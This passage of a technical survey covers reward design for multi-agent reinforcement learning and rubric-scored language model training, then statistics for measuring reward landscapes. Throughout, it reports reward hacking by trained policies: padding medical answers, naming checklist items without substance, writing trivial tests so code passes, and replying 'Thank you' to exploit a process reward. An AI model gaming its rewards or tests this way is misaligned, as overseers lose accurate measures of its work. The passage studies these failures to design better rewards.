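The global reward is 0.024 higher if the agent moves. But the agents in this experiment picked an action at random 5 percent of the time, so about five of the other 99 do so in any round. If one of them moves from the crowded section to a section of seven, the global reward falls by the same amount. The agent would therefore have to average over many rounds to detect the benefit of its own choice. The difference reward is also 0.024 higher if the agent moves, but it depends only on the number of people on the agent's own section. In simulations of this problem, Devlin and colleagues found that local rewards performed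 poorly, global rewards significantly better and difference rewards better still.

Wolpert and colleagues had found the same order in a similar problem, in which 168 agents each choose one of seven nights to visit a bar. The local reward divides each night's value equally among the agents who attend. In a typical run, the average total after 2,000 weeks was 3.25 with local rewards, 6.01 with global rewards and 13.05 with difference rewards. Agents with the global reward eventually reached the best arrangement, but they took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as agents with the difference reward. With the local reward, performance got worse as the agents learned.

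This failure occurred even though the local rewards added up exactly to the global reward, because an agent that raises its own reward can reduce the others' rewards by more than it gains. Bagnell and Ng (2005), in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, nevertheless give a reason to use local rewards. They proved that, in the worst case, algorithms that learn from a global reward alone need a number of examples that grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents. Some algorithms can avoid this limit by using local rewards.

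Agogino and Tumer tested whether factoredness and learnability can identify a good reward without a full training run. Thirty simulated rovers explored a plane containing points of interest, and only the closest observation of each point counted towards the global reward. A local reward that credited each rover for its own observations, regardless of the others, was often misaligned with the global reward in part of the state space. Agogino and Tumer recorded the states that rovers reached by random actions, calculated both properties at those states and plotted them. In the harder version of the task, where the points moved between episodes, this was about a hundred times faster than choosing a reward by full simulation.

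The same idea could apply to a proxy reward and a true objective, though this is an inference. One could make a set of small edits to an answer and calculate the share that move the proxy reward and the true objective in the same direction. Unlike the hackability test of Skalse and colleagues, this share would indicate how often a small-step search meets a misleading step. Calculating it requires measuring the true objective, for example by having physicians rate the answer before and after each edit.

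### Parts of an answer as agents

The sentences of an answer resemble agents that share limited space. A holistic score given to every sentence is then a global reward, and so is a checklist total if training credits it to the whole answer. If designers instead credit each sentence only for the criteria it satisfies, the rewards are local. A reminder would then earn its point even if it pushed the advice about an ambulance out of sight.

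A difference reward for a sentence would be the score of the full answer minus the score of the answer without that sentence. A needless reminder would have a negative value if the judge marks answers down for burying their advice, but a positive one if the score comes from a checklist that counts reminders. Difference rewards are factored with respect to whatever G the designers supply, so if G is a flawed proxy, they help the policy find the flaw sooner.

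Removing a part is also an ambiguous test of its value when parts overlap. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) compares ways of crediting a team of language models, including a case where two members report the same finding and a third makes only wrong claims. A reward for individual success gives both reporters full credit. A team reward gives the third member as much as the others. Shapley credit, which averages each member's contribution over all orders in which the team could have formed, splits credit for the finding between the two reporters and penalises each member for its own wrong claims. A difference reward would give the two reporters nothing for the finding, because the team would still have it if either one dropped out. Similarly, if two sentences both say to call an ambulance, each would appear worthless, although deleting both could be dangerous.

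In a team of language models, removing an agent also changes what later agents read. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, prove that this can bias comparisons between agents, and that running more samples doesn't remove the bias. Their method, C3, replaces one message with alternatives that the same agent might have written. The rest of the team then finishes the task several times from each alternative, and C3 compares that alternative's average reward with the average for the others. The comparison is accurate if the record of the conversation contains everything that affects what happens next.

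They tested C3 on a team in which one model writes a plan and another writes the solution. With four continuations per alternative, C3's rankings had a correlation of 0.69 with a reference based on 16 continuations. Two such references had a correlation of 0.73 with each other. For rankings by a critic, a model trained to predict the value of each message, the correlation with the reference was 0.29. Training with C3 gave 8.28 points higher accuracy on the mathematics benchmark MATH500 than training with MAGRPO, the stronger of two existing methods they compared.

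Many older methods build the team's value from separate values for each agent, and in doing so make some form of the assumption that a better message from one agent always helps the team. C3 doesn't make this assumption. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes the assumption as hard to justify for language, since the effect of a message can depend strongly on its context and can even change direction. In landscape terms, the older methods rule out sign epistasis.

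Some recent systems do not assign credit to individual agents. *Avalon-M1* (2026) trains every agent on one collective reward, and cites earlier experiments on StarCraft tasks in which agents with shared parameters performed as well with only a team reward as with methods that estimate each agent's contribution. *s³* (2026) has eight independent teams attempt the same problem and compares their total rewards, as GRPO compares single answers. The comparison reinforces behaviour that separates successful teams from failed ones, while behaviour common to both cancels out. A global reward can therefore be learnable if the system generates enough comparable attempts. However, bad habits can cancel out too. If all eight teams pad their reports equally, the comparison gives no signal to shorten them.

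## Summed and joint scoring in language model training

If comparing attempts can't discourage padding, the reward itself has to account for it. Designers usually split the reward into parts and state what each part is for.

Wang and colleagues argue for this using the compression argument described earlier, which they call the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. They also apply it to rewards that don't come from human preferences. If another model supplies the preferences, the reward inherits that model's blind spots. Programs that check final answers in mathematics or code are more objective, but they don't check the reasoning, so a lucky guess gets full reward. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend rating several qualities separately, scoring individual steps, and writing the criteria out as checklists.

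Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, add two practical reasons. People can read a checklist to see why an answer scored well, and edit it to change what training rewards. But GRPO still needs one number per answer, so designers must combine the parts. The survey lists several ways to do this, including weighted sums, products over steps and learned rules.

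### Mistaken verdicts and missing criteria

Scoring with a checklist gives a verdict on every criterion, so researchers can see which criteria account for a rising score. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses these verdicts to separate two problems. The judge may mark a criterion as met when it isn't, or the checklist may omit something important.

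They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three frontier models then checked the same answers against the same criteria. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated

exploitation rate = (weight of newly accepted criteria that all three reference models reject) / (weight of all newly accepted criteria).

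Under the weak judge, this rate rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. Under the stronger judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent with no upward trend. Even without any hacking, a verdict that has just changed to "met" is more likely than average to be a mistake, so the rise is better evidence of hacking than the starting level. On HealthBench, a separate benchmark of medical conversations, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, but its training reward did not reflect this decline.

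In 36 percent of the 53,447 mistakes, the judge accepted a criterion with several requirements when the answer met only some of them. In another 35 percent, it credited the answer with something it did not state, and in the remaining 29 percent it accepted a loose match, such as the right topic without the right claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, divided among the three kinds in almost the same proportions.

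Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell, without using the three reference models, when real improvement stops. They show the policy the checklist, let it write answers, and measure how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the checklist. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the checklist's requirements. In all four main runs, the gap's correlation with the reference models' scores was between 0.91 and 0.97.

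A stronger judge did not solve the second problem. After medical training with it, the reference models preferred the trained policy's answers on 86 percent of prompts when they used the checklist, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78 percent when they did not. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while conciseness fell by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85.

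One possible reason is how the checklists were weighted. About 90 percent of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a kind of formatting. Less than 9 percent went to checking that statements were true or that unwanted material was absent. Listing what a good answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble. During training, the share of "contains" criteria that answers satisfied rose from 28 to 43 percent, while the share of other criteria they satisfied fell from 52 to 50 percent.

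Mahmoud and colleagues present this as a correlation, and they had only one training run per configuration. They summed the verdicts in every run, so their results can't separate the effect of a one-sided checklist from the effect of summing its verdicts.

### One checklist combined in different ways

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* varies how the criteria are combined into a reward and keeps the criteria fixed. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO for 300 steps on medical questions, with roughly thirty criteria per question, and ran each set-up with three random seeds. One version of the reward was the ordinary weighted sum. For another, a language model sorted the criteria into two to five groups without rewording them. The judge accepted a group only if the answer met every criterion in it, and the reward was the sum of the accepted groups' weights. In a holistic version, the judge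 read the whole checklist and gave the answer a single score from 1 to 10.

The researchers scored the trained policies on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's own detailed criteria for each question, which resemble the training checklists. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians agreed on and that were not used in training, such as the earlier one about not burying a referral.

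| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Sum over criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Joint groups, same wording | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| One holistic score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| Joint groups, rewritten | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| Whole checklist rewritten as one condition | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |

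Summed scoring raised coverage by 5.5 points and cut appropriateness by 28.1. Grouping the same criteria recovered 8.9 of the lost appropriateness points and holistic scoring recovered 10.7, and both also improved coverage. How the verdicts are combined therefore matters a good deal, but under either alternative more than 60 percent of the loss remained and answers were still more than three times as long as the untrained model's. Part of the reason is that the joint reward is still a sum over groups, so material that completes another group earns credit.

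The researchers recommend using the rewritten groups. A language model turns each group into a short description of what a good answer achieves. The description ends with a failure clause, which names something that voids the whole group, such as delaying urgent care. Removing the failure clauses lowered appropriateness from 36.8 to 34.5.

The last row of the table shows the extreme case of joint scoring, with only one condition to meet. In about two thirds of the sampled groups of answers, every answer received the same reward, which is the flat stretch described earlier for strict joint conditions. Appropriateness did not fall, but coverage ended 1.5 points lower than with several conditions.

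The ordering was the same for the larger Qwen3-8B. Its appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5 with the sum, to about 41 with joint groups, and to 47.6 with the holistic score. At the smaller scale, three judge models all rated the sum worst but differed on the size of the loss. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which produced the scores in the table, agrees with physicians almost as well as physicians agree with one another. Under a judge from the same family as the training judge, the sum caused a much smaller loss, from 78.0 to 69.8, and holistic scoring removed nearly all of it.

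### What each reward pays for before training

The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how each reward changed. Anyone can run this test on a reward before training a policy. The changes below are in points out of 100.

| Edit to the answer | Sum | Joint groups, same wording | One holistic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item from the checklist without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 |
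| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −1.7 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 |
| Drop the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Summed scoring gives a large reward for just mentioning an item from the list. A policy could delete its most important recommendation, mention one more item, and make a net gain of about six points if the two effects add. Joint groups remove the reward for mentions, as one would expect if most groups still fail for other reasons after a mention is added.

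None of the three rewards does much to preserve the key advice. Dropping it lowers the reward by about as much as a harmless paraphrase raises it, so the drop is hard to distinguish from noise in the judge. Under joint scoring, this is probably because the group containing the advice often fails already, so omitting the advice can't lower its score further. Joint scoring therefore seems to help mainly by reducing the reward gained from padding, which fits the partial recovery that the researchers found after training.

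### Length, drift and weights

Length does not seem to explain the low appropriateness scores, although trained answers were about four times as long as untrained ones. When the researchers halved the maximum length for the summed reward, answers became 42 percent shorter, but appropriateness rose only from 26.0 to 27.1. The decision can evidently be hard to find in a shorter answer too.

They also tried a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from its starting model. Small penalties left appropriateness between 25.8 and 27.9 and reduced coverage. The largest raised appropriateness to 49.3, but coverage was only 1.8 points above the untrained model's, so the policy had learned little. With a moderate penalty, the rewritten joint groups reached an appropriateness of 48.0 and a coverage of 30.5, which is higher than the summed reward's coverage at nearly the same appropriateness.

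Changing the weights did not help. Appropriateness ended at 25.3 after the researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, removed the weight from duplicates and formatting, and penalized needless tests. The earlier example with one critical and two easy criteria suggests why. Tripling the critical weight there would still leave each easy criterion with four times the push of the critical one.

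The training data don't seem to be at fault either. The researchers trained a copy of the model to imitate published example answers to similar prompts, each the best of six by its checklist score. Its appropriateness rose from 54.1 before training to 66.3. Choosing the best of six answers puts far less optimization pressure on a flawed score than 300 steps of reinforcement learning, although the result also depends on how good the original answers were.

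### Medicine, science, dialogue and writing

The same researchers trained separate policies for science, dialogue and writing. To compare the four domains, they scored every policy on the same four general criteria, such as answering the main request first and avoiding repetition. They also measured how much the summed reward rises when a response names a checklist item and when it adds correct, relevant material that no criterion requests.

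| Domain | Appropriateness change with the sum | Change with rewritten joint groups | Sum's payment for naming an item | Sum's payment for unrequested material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

Scoring in medicine rewards both shortcuts, and the harm is greatest there. In science, a typical criterion requires a derivation, so naming a term earns nothing. The policy has to add real content, but much of it is superfluous, which lowers appropriateness.

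The writing reward gives almost as much credit for extra material as the medical one, yet training improved the writing. The researchers leave the reason open. One possible reason is that a story or an essay often gets better with more material, whereas a parent with a feverish baby needs one clear instruction. If so, the credit given for extra material shows how a policy will change, but whether that change does any harm depends on the task.

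Changing only how the criteria were combined had much the same effect in dialogue as in medicine. In science, grouping the original criteria or scoring them holistically recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for the rewritten groups, so the wording mattered more there. The science checklists had 7 or 8 criteria per question and included negative weights, while the others had about thirty positively weighted criteria. Four domains were too few to separate the effect of the subject from that of the checklist's form.

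It is unclear whether the science policy got worse. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, judging whole answers without a checklist, preferred the trained policy in 262 of 300 science comparisons because its answers were more complete. Another judge, GPT-5.6-luna, preferred the untrained model in about 90 percent of the comparisons it decided because the trained policy's answers were too long.

### Credit that depends on other criteria

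Joint groups treat all their members alike, but real criteria often depend on one another in only one direction. Naming the right drug is useful by itself, but explaining how to take a drug is useful only if the answer names the right one. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes false credit propagation, the error that occurs when scores are summed without accounting for this dependence. The judge may correctly find that the answer gives clear instructions, and the sum then includes credit for them even though the drug is wrong.

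Their remedy, GEAR, draws arrows from each prerequisite to the criteria that depend on it. Let pᵢ be the judge's score for criterion i, read as the probability that the answer meets it. The adjusted score qᵢ multiplies pᵢ by one factor for each prerequisite j:

qᵢ = pᵢ × product over j of [qⱼ + (1 − qⱼ) × λ]

λ is the share of the credit that remains if the prerequisite fails. Lv and colleagues set it to 0.6 for weak prerequisites, 0.2 for strong ones, and 0 for conditions that determine whether a criterion applies. Suppose the instructions score 0.9 and the choice of drug, a strong prerequisite, scores 0.1. The instructions then count for 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.25. The final reward is a weighted sum of the adjusted scores.

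Lv and colleagues compared GEAR with an ordinary sum and with hard gating, which gives a criterion no credit unless its prerequisites pass. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with each reward and averaged its scores on medical, writing and legal benchmarks. The average was 66.4 with the sum, 64.0 with hard gating and 72.6 with GEAR. The three rewards ranked in the same order with a Llama model.

A strict joint condition did worse than a plain sum here, the opposite of the result in the medical experiment. Noisy verdicts are a likely cause, because one mistaken "no" on a prerequisite removes the credit for everything that depends on it. In 300 human-labelled cases, hard gating preserved only 23 percent of the legitimate credit, while GEAR preserved 65 percent and still blocked most of the false credit.

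The dependencies also have to be right. When Lv and colleagues rearranged them at random, the medical score fell slightly below the plain sum's. These benchmarks score answers against checklists, so they measure something closer to coverage than to appropriateness. People who compared 250 pairs of answers without knowing their origin preferred GEAR's in 73 percent of the decided cases. But they judged how well the answers fitted the checklist, and no domain experts checked the facts.

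### Scoring steps and scoring outcomes

In mathematics, the parts of a reward often correspond to the steps of a solution. An outcome reward checks only the final answer. A process reward model scores every step, which gives the policy more to learn from. Wang and colleagues think it also makes the policy less likely to be rewarded for bad reasoning that happens to end in the right answer. But *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) notes that the developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 listed process reward models among their unsuccessful attempts, and it also cites their work for the danger that a policy will hack rewards produced by a neural network.

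They trace the problem to the sum. Reinforcement learning normally credits a step with its own reward plus all later rewards. In one of their examples, a model first writes three steps of general thinking and then six steps of a solution that goes wrong. The process model's scores, in order, are

0.97, 0.75, 0.99, 0.90, −0.53, 0.70, −0.70, −0.22, −0.32.

The step rewards add up to 2.54, and the first step receives all of that as credit even though the final answer is wrong. All three thinking steps get positive credit and all six solution steps get negative credit, so the policy learns to think at length and never solve the problem.

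Cheng and colleagues replace the sum with the minimum, arguing that a chain of reasoning is only as good as its worst step. The worst step here scores −0.70, so that step and every step before it receive a credit of −0.70, and later steps receive none. In practice they use a smooth approximation of the minimum that gives the lowest scores the most weight.

They compared the two rules on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the same process model. With the sum, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the average score on five mathematics benchmarks had dropped to about 30, from 39.5 before training. Adding outcome rewards for a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse. With the minimum, the score rose to 49.3, slightly above the 48.3 from outcome rewards alone. Combining the minimum with outcome rewards for a tenth of the problems gave the highest score, 53.3.

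Using the minimum delayed hacking but did not stop it. At about step 270, the policy trained only on process rewards began to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The process model scores each step without access to later steps, so its scores could not reflect the missing solution.

The two rules fail in opposite directions, perhaps partly because of how they treat added steps. A sum encourages padding because any added step with a positive score raises it, while a minimum encourages saying as little as possible because an added step can never raise it. An average over steps would avoid both pressures to some extent, so comparing it with the minimum would help to show whether the policy benefits from attention to the worst step or just from no longer being rewarded for extra ones.

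Outcome rewards also have weaknesses. In another run, Cheng and colleagues doubled the process rewards and kept the outcome check. The check began to mark some long, highly repetitive answers correct, and training collapsed within five updates.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) examines a different consequence of adding up rewards over time, which is that an early step can earn credit by making a later reward easier to get. In one experiment, a language model first writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. In the first step, the model is rewarded for tests that are valid and correct, whether or not they cover the problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were trivial to pass, for example because they all had the same correct output. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set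 of good tests.

MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) credits each step only with its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing the outcome. When the model writes the tests, it gets no credit for its code passing them later, so training doesn't favor easy tests. In the experiment, MONA earned a lower measured reward than ordinary training but did much better on the good tests.

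Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA can't prevent a hack that takes a single step, such as flattering the user, and that it may stop a policy from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Padding a medical answer that receives one reward at the end is also a single-step hack.

### Whether summation is the common weakness

The medical experiment and *Stop Summation* both fit the earlier argument against sums, that each extra item or step raises the total regardless of the others. On this view, designers can split a reward into as many parts as they like, provided they don't add the parts up.

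Changing the criteria can also help as much as changing how they are combined. In the medical experiment, the researchers kept the sum but added one criterion to every checklist: the answer should address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, almost the same as with joint groups. The test favored this change, because the new criterion made up between a sixth and a third of the total weight and covered nearly the same qualities as the physicians' criteria. Still, a sum can recover as much as joint groups when a heavily weighted criterion covers the right quality. Adding the same criterion to holistic scoring raised appropriateness from 36.7 to 44.1, so the two remedies work together.

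Lv and colleagues found a similar result when they wrote each prerequisite into the text of the criteria that depend on it and scored with an ordinary sum. The average score across both models rose from 66.5 to 70.2, which is more than half of GEAR's gain.

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also keep an equally weighted sum and repair the checklist before training. A language model tries to write a bad answer that earns full marks. If a separate judge confirms the defect, another model revises the checklist to catch it, and the cycle repeats for up to seven rounds. An answer that named Paris as the capital of France but placed it in Asia earned full marks on one faulty checklist. When used to pick the better of two answers, the repaired checklists were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for checklists that a model wrote in one go. Policies trained on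 the repaired checklists did best in 13 of 15 comparisons with other ways of generating checklists. Yang and colleagues did not test whether joint scoring would improve the results further.

Hacking also occurs without a plain sum over criteria or steps. The policy trained on the minimum ended up writing "Thank you", and holistic scoring left medical answers far worse than the untrained model's. In the programming experiment, requiring both valid tests and passing code would probably not have helped, because easy tests are valid and the code passes them, so the hack would still have earned the full reward.

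The medical experiment does not fully separate summation from decomposition either. With joint groups, the judge gives two to five verdicts instead of about thirty, so the answer is divided less finely and the parts are also combined differently. Holistic scoring removes the separate verdicts entirely. A cleaner test would keep a verdict for every criterion and have a program apply the joint condition. Hard gating comes closest to this, and it did worse than summing.

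Errors in the verdicts could account for this. Mahmoud and colleagues' stronger judge agreed with their reference models on about 92 percent of criteria. If errors are independent, all eight verdicts in a group of eight are right only about half the time (0.92⁸ ≈ 0.51), and a program that multiplies the verdicts does nothing to correct the errors. A judge that reads the whole group at once can be more lenient, and sometimes too lenient. Among the most common mistakes Mahmoud and colleagues found was accepting a criterion when only some of its requirements were met. Joint scoring by a language model may therefore be closer in practice to partial credit than to a strict condition. The medical results are consistent with this, since giving the rewritten groups four levels of credit instead of pass or fail changed appropriateness by only half a point.

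## Statistics that measure a reward landscape before training

The medical researchers edited answers in only one way at a time, so they couldn't measure how edits interact. That requires making two edits separately and then together.

### Two edits and four scores

Consider an answer to a parent whose child has a fever. Edit a adds a reassuring paragraph, and edit b adds advice to go to hospital at once. Suppose the judge gives the original answer 0.40, the answer with only a 0.50, the answer with only b 0.45, and the answer with both 0.35. These numbers are invented. The interaction is

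both + neither − a only − b only = 0.35 + 0.40 − 0.50 − 0.45 = −0.20.

Without interaction, the answer with both edits would score 0.55. Reassurance adds 0.10 to the original answer but subtracts 0.10 from one that already advises taking the child to hospital. The hospital advice adds 0.05 to the original answer but subtracts 0.15 from the reassuring one. Each edit changes the other's effect from positive to negative, which is called reciprocal sign epistasis. The four answers contain two peaks, "a only" and "b only", and a search that adds the hospital advice first stops at "b only", the lower peak.

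To repeat this on a real reward, a designer would sample answers from the starting policy and list possible edits. For many pairs of edits, the designer would then score the answers with neither edit, with each edit alone, and with both. Each set of four scores describes only two edits in one answer, so landscape researchers average over many sets.

### How often and how strongly edits interact

The share of pairs with sign epistasis depends only on whether each edit raises or lowers the score. A designer can therefore calculate it using a judge that gives unreliable numbers but can pick the better of two answers. *Quantitative analyses of empirical fitness landscapes* (Szendro, Schenk and colleagues, 2012) calculated it for ten biological landscapes. Reciprocal sign epistasis accounted for 0 to 24 percent of pairs, compared with a third on a house-of-cards landscape.

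Sign epistasis is "simple" if the effect of only one of the two changes reverses sign. Ribeca, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *Simple sign epistasis and evolutionary detours in fitness landscapes*, prove that this is exactly what makes detours possible. In a detour, a search makes a change on its way uphill and later undoes it. For example, adding a disclaimer might raise a vague answer's reward from 0.40 to 0.45, and adding precise advice might then raise it to 0.55. If the advice scores 0.60 without the disclaimer, the search ends by deleting the disclaimer. A habit that appears and then fades during training could be such a detour.

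The correlation γ, which Ghafari and colleagues used to compare landscapes, also takes the size of the effects into account. Ferretti, Weinreich and colleagues (2015), in *Epistasis and constraints in fitness landscapes*, introduced it and show that it equals

γ = 1 − (average squared interaction) / (2 × average squared effect of a single edit).

In the fever example, the squared interaction is 0.04 and the average squared effect is 0.01125, so γ is −0.78. At the minimum of −1, every edit's effect would reverse completely. Ferretti and colleagues found a γ of 0.85 for five mutations that together make bacteria resistant to an antibiotic, and that landscape had one peak. For five harmful mutations in a mould, γ was 0.33 and the landscape had four peaks.

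Sometimes a designer can't make both edits, for instance because they rewrite the same sentence. Ferretti and colleagues therefore also express γ through the correlation between the scores of answers one edit apart, ρ₁, and two edits apart, ρ₂:

γ = (ρ₁ − ρ₂) / (1 − ρ₁).

This version doesn't need complete sets of four. Another version measures how much one edit changes the effects of all the others. It could test the earlier suggestion that a checklist reward resembles a star, since the decision about urgency would then change far more effects than a reminder does.

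Landscapes with the same γ can have very different shares of simple and reciprocal sign epistasis. For γ = 0.9, formulas from Ribeca and colleagues imply that about 22 percent of pairs show the simple kind and 3 percent the reciprocal kind if the interactions have no particular arrangement. If the parts interact in separate blocks, each kind accounts for about 3 percent. Measuring the two shares along with γ can therefore help show how the interactions are arranged, which γ alone cannot do.

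### How much of the score is additive

The roughness-to-slope ratio measures how badly an additive model fits the scores. In this model, each edit has a fixed effect, chosen to fit the scores of all the answers as closely as possible. The slope is the average size of these effects, and the roughness is the typical size of the remaining errors. In the fever example, the best fixed effects are 0 for the reassurance and −0.05 for the hospital advice. The slope is then 0.025, every error is 0.05, and the ratio is 2. The reassurance has no effect in the additive model, although adding it always changes the score by 0.10.

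The ratio tends to grow with the number of parts, so Szendro and colleagues compared landscapes using sets of four mutations. The ratio ranged from 0.12 to 1.32, and random scores gave 2.42. It also depends on the scale of measurement. In one landscape of antibiotic resistance, an additive model fitted the logarithms of the measurements much better than the measurements themselves. If four answers score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8, the interaction is 0.2 on the original scale but zero on a logarithmic one. Sign epistasis is less sensitive to scale, because a change of scale that preserves the ranking of the answers can't create or remove it.

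The amplitude spectrum divides the variation in scores among single edits, pairs, triples and larger groups. To calculate it, one codes each edit as +1 if present and −1 if absent, then writes the score as a constant plus a term for each edit and each product of edits. Each term's share of the variation is proportional to its squared coefficient. In the example, single edits account for 20 percent of the variation and the pair for 80 percent.

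*Exact Results for Amplitude Spectra of Fitness Landscapes* (Neidhart, Szendro and Krug, 2013) derives the average spectrum of the NK model. With K = 4, single parts account for about 16 percent of the variation, whatever the total number of parts. But with a thousand parts γ is 0.996, which suggests almost no interaction. Both figures are correct because each part interacts with only a few others, so a random pair of changes rarely interacts, even though most of the variation comes from interactions. Reporting only one of these statistics could make the same reward look either smooth or rugged.

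The spectrum also doesn't depend on which parts interact. The block and star landscapes described earlier have the same average spectrum but very different numbers of peaks.

### Walks through the landscape

Autocorrelation uses a chain of answers, each made from the previous one by a random edit. The statistic ρ(k) is the correlation between scores k steps apart. *Measuring the Evolvability Landscape to study Neutrality* (2007) gives Edward Weinberger's formula for the correlation length:

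τ = −1 / ln ρ(1).

A one-step correlation of 0.9 gives a correlation length of about 9.5 steps, and 0.5 gives about 1.4. A longer correlation length means a smoother landscape. Measuring one-step correlation could be useful for a reward with several dimensions, because in the earlier calculation each dimension's variance and one-step correlation determine its expected share of the first gain.

Using the correlation length assumes that correlations decline exponentially. A random walk also represents the landscape only if its statistics are the same everywhere, as *Set-based Multiobjective Fitness Landscapes* (2012) notes. Language model prompts can violate this second assumption. *SAGE* (2026), a method for improving prompts, measures how prompts' accuracy varies with their distance in meaning. The prompts cluster by strategy and each strategy has its own typical accuracy, so the usual calculation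 produced spurious negative correlations. The researchers therefore took half the average squared difference in accuracy between prompts at each distance and fitted a curve to it. The curve's height at distance zero estimates the measurement noise. The estimated correlation at a distance of 0.2 was about 0.74 on the FiNER benchmark but 0.32 on two others. However, the fitted curve can't represent real negative correlations, such as the one-step correlation of −0.8 in the fever example.

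A random walk also spends most of its time among mediocre candidates that a search would soon leave. *A Study of Fitness Landscapes for Neuroevolution* (2020) uses walks that favour better candidates and calculates autocorrelation for both training and test scores along the same walk. A designer could do the same with a proxy reward and a trusted score, meaning a careful measurement of the true objective, such as a physician's rating.

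Verel, Collard and Clergue (2007), in *Where are Bottlenecks in NK Fitness Landscapes?*, used the scores of neighbouring candidates to predict where a search would stall. With 20 parts and K = 15, the best neighbour of a candidate with score f scored 0.2f + 0.516 on average. Above f = 0.645, this is lower than f, so even the best single change lowers the score on average. Hill climbing stopped at an average of 0.667, while the highest peak was 0.792. Plotting the best neighbour's score against the candidate's own score for a proxy reward could show roughly how far single edits can raise it, though a policy that changes many things at once could go further.

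### Distance to the best answer

Fitness-distance correlation is the correlation between candidates' scores and their distances from the best candidate. Jones and Forrest proposed it in *Fitness Distance Correlation as a Measure of Problem Difficulty for Genetic Algorithms* as a measure of how hard a problem is for genetic algorithms, which keep a population of candidates and recombine the better ones. A problem counts as straightforward if the correlation is −0.15 or lower, because scores then tend to rise towards the best candidate, and as misleading if it is 0.15 or higher. The fever example has a correlation of −0.32, so it counts as straightforward, although a search that starts at "b only" is stuck.

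Altenberg (1997), in *Fitness Distance Correlation Analysis*, constructed a counterexample in which candidates are strings of zeros and ones, the best string is all ones, and strings score higher if they switch less often between 0 and 1. Flipping every digit leaves the number of switches unchanged but moves a string close to the best one far away from it. The correlation between score and distance from the best string is therefore almost exactly zero, and a plot of the two shows no useful pattern either. Yet a genetic algorithm solved the problem easily. With 50 digits, it found the best string in 41 percent of runs after trying about a billionth of all possible strings.

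The measure failed because it counted differing digits, while the algorithm moved by exchanging whole segments between strings. When Altenberg counted distance in exchanges, the correlation predicted success. Evolvability, the chance that a new candidate beats its parents, also predicted success. Altenberg also warns that the correlation between parents' and offspring's scores can mislead. If the offspring of better parents vary more but score no better on average, the correlation is zero, yet selection can still make rapid progress.

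Other counterexamples show the opposite error, where the measure rates a problem as highly misleading but a simple hill climber solves it easily. The measure also requires knowing the best candidate in advance, as *Fitness landscape of the cellular automata majority problem* (2007) notes. Nobody knows the highest-scoring answer under a language model judge, but designers may know a particular hacked answer and could check whether the proxy rises as answers become more like it.

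### Agreement with the true objective

All these statistics describe the proxy alone. Suppose the judge gives the same four scores in two cases. In one, the patient is a six-week-old baby who needs urgent care, and in the other an older child with a mild cold. The invented trusted scores differ:

| The answer contains | Proxy reward | Trusted score, baby | Trusted score, older child |
|---|---|---|---|
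| Neither edit | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Reassurance only | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Hospital advice only | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The proxy is equally rugged in both cases, and a search that takes the largest gain adds the reassurance. Adding it halves the trusted score for the baby and doubles the score for the older child.

The autocorrelation, roughness-to-slope ratio, spectrum, γ and shares of sign epistasis would all stay the same if every score from the judge changed sign, so none of them can distinguish a good reward from its exact opposite.

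*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that, for language models, the training landscape is flat when a reward model's scores vary little across the policy's outputs, however well those scores agree with the true reward. Even a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore make progress arbitrarily slow. The same reward model can also give one language model a steep slope and another a nearly flat one, so designers should measure the landscape on the model they plan to train.

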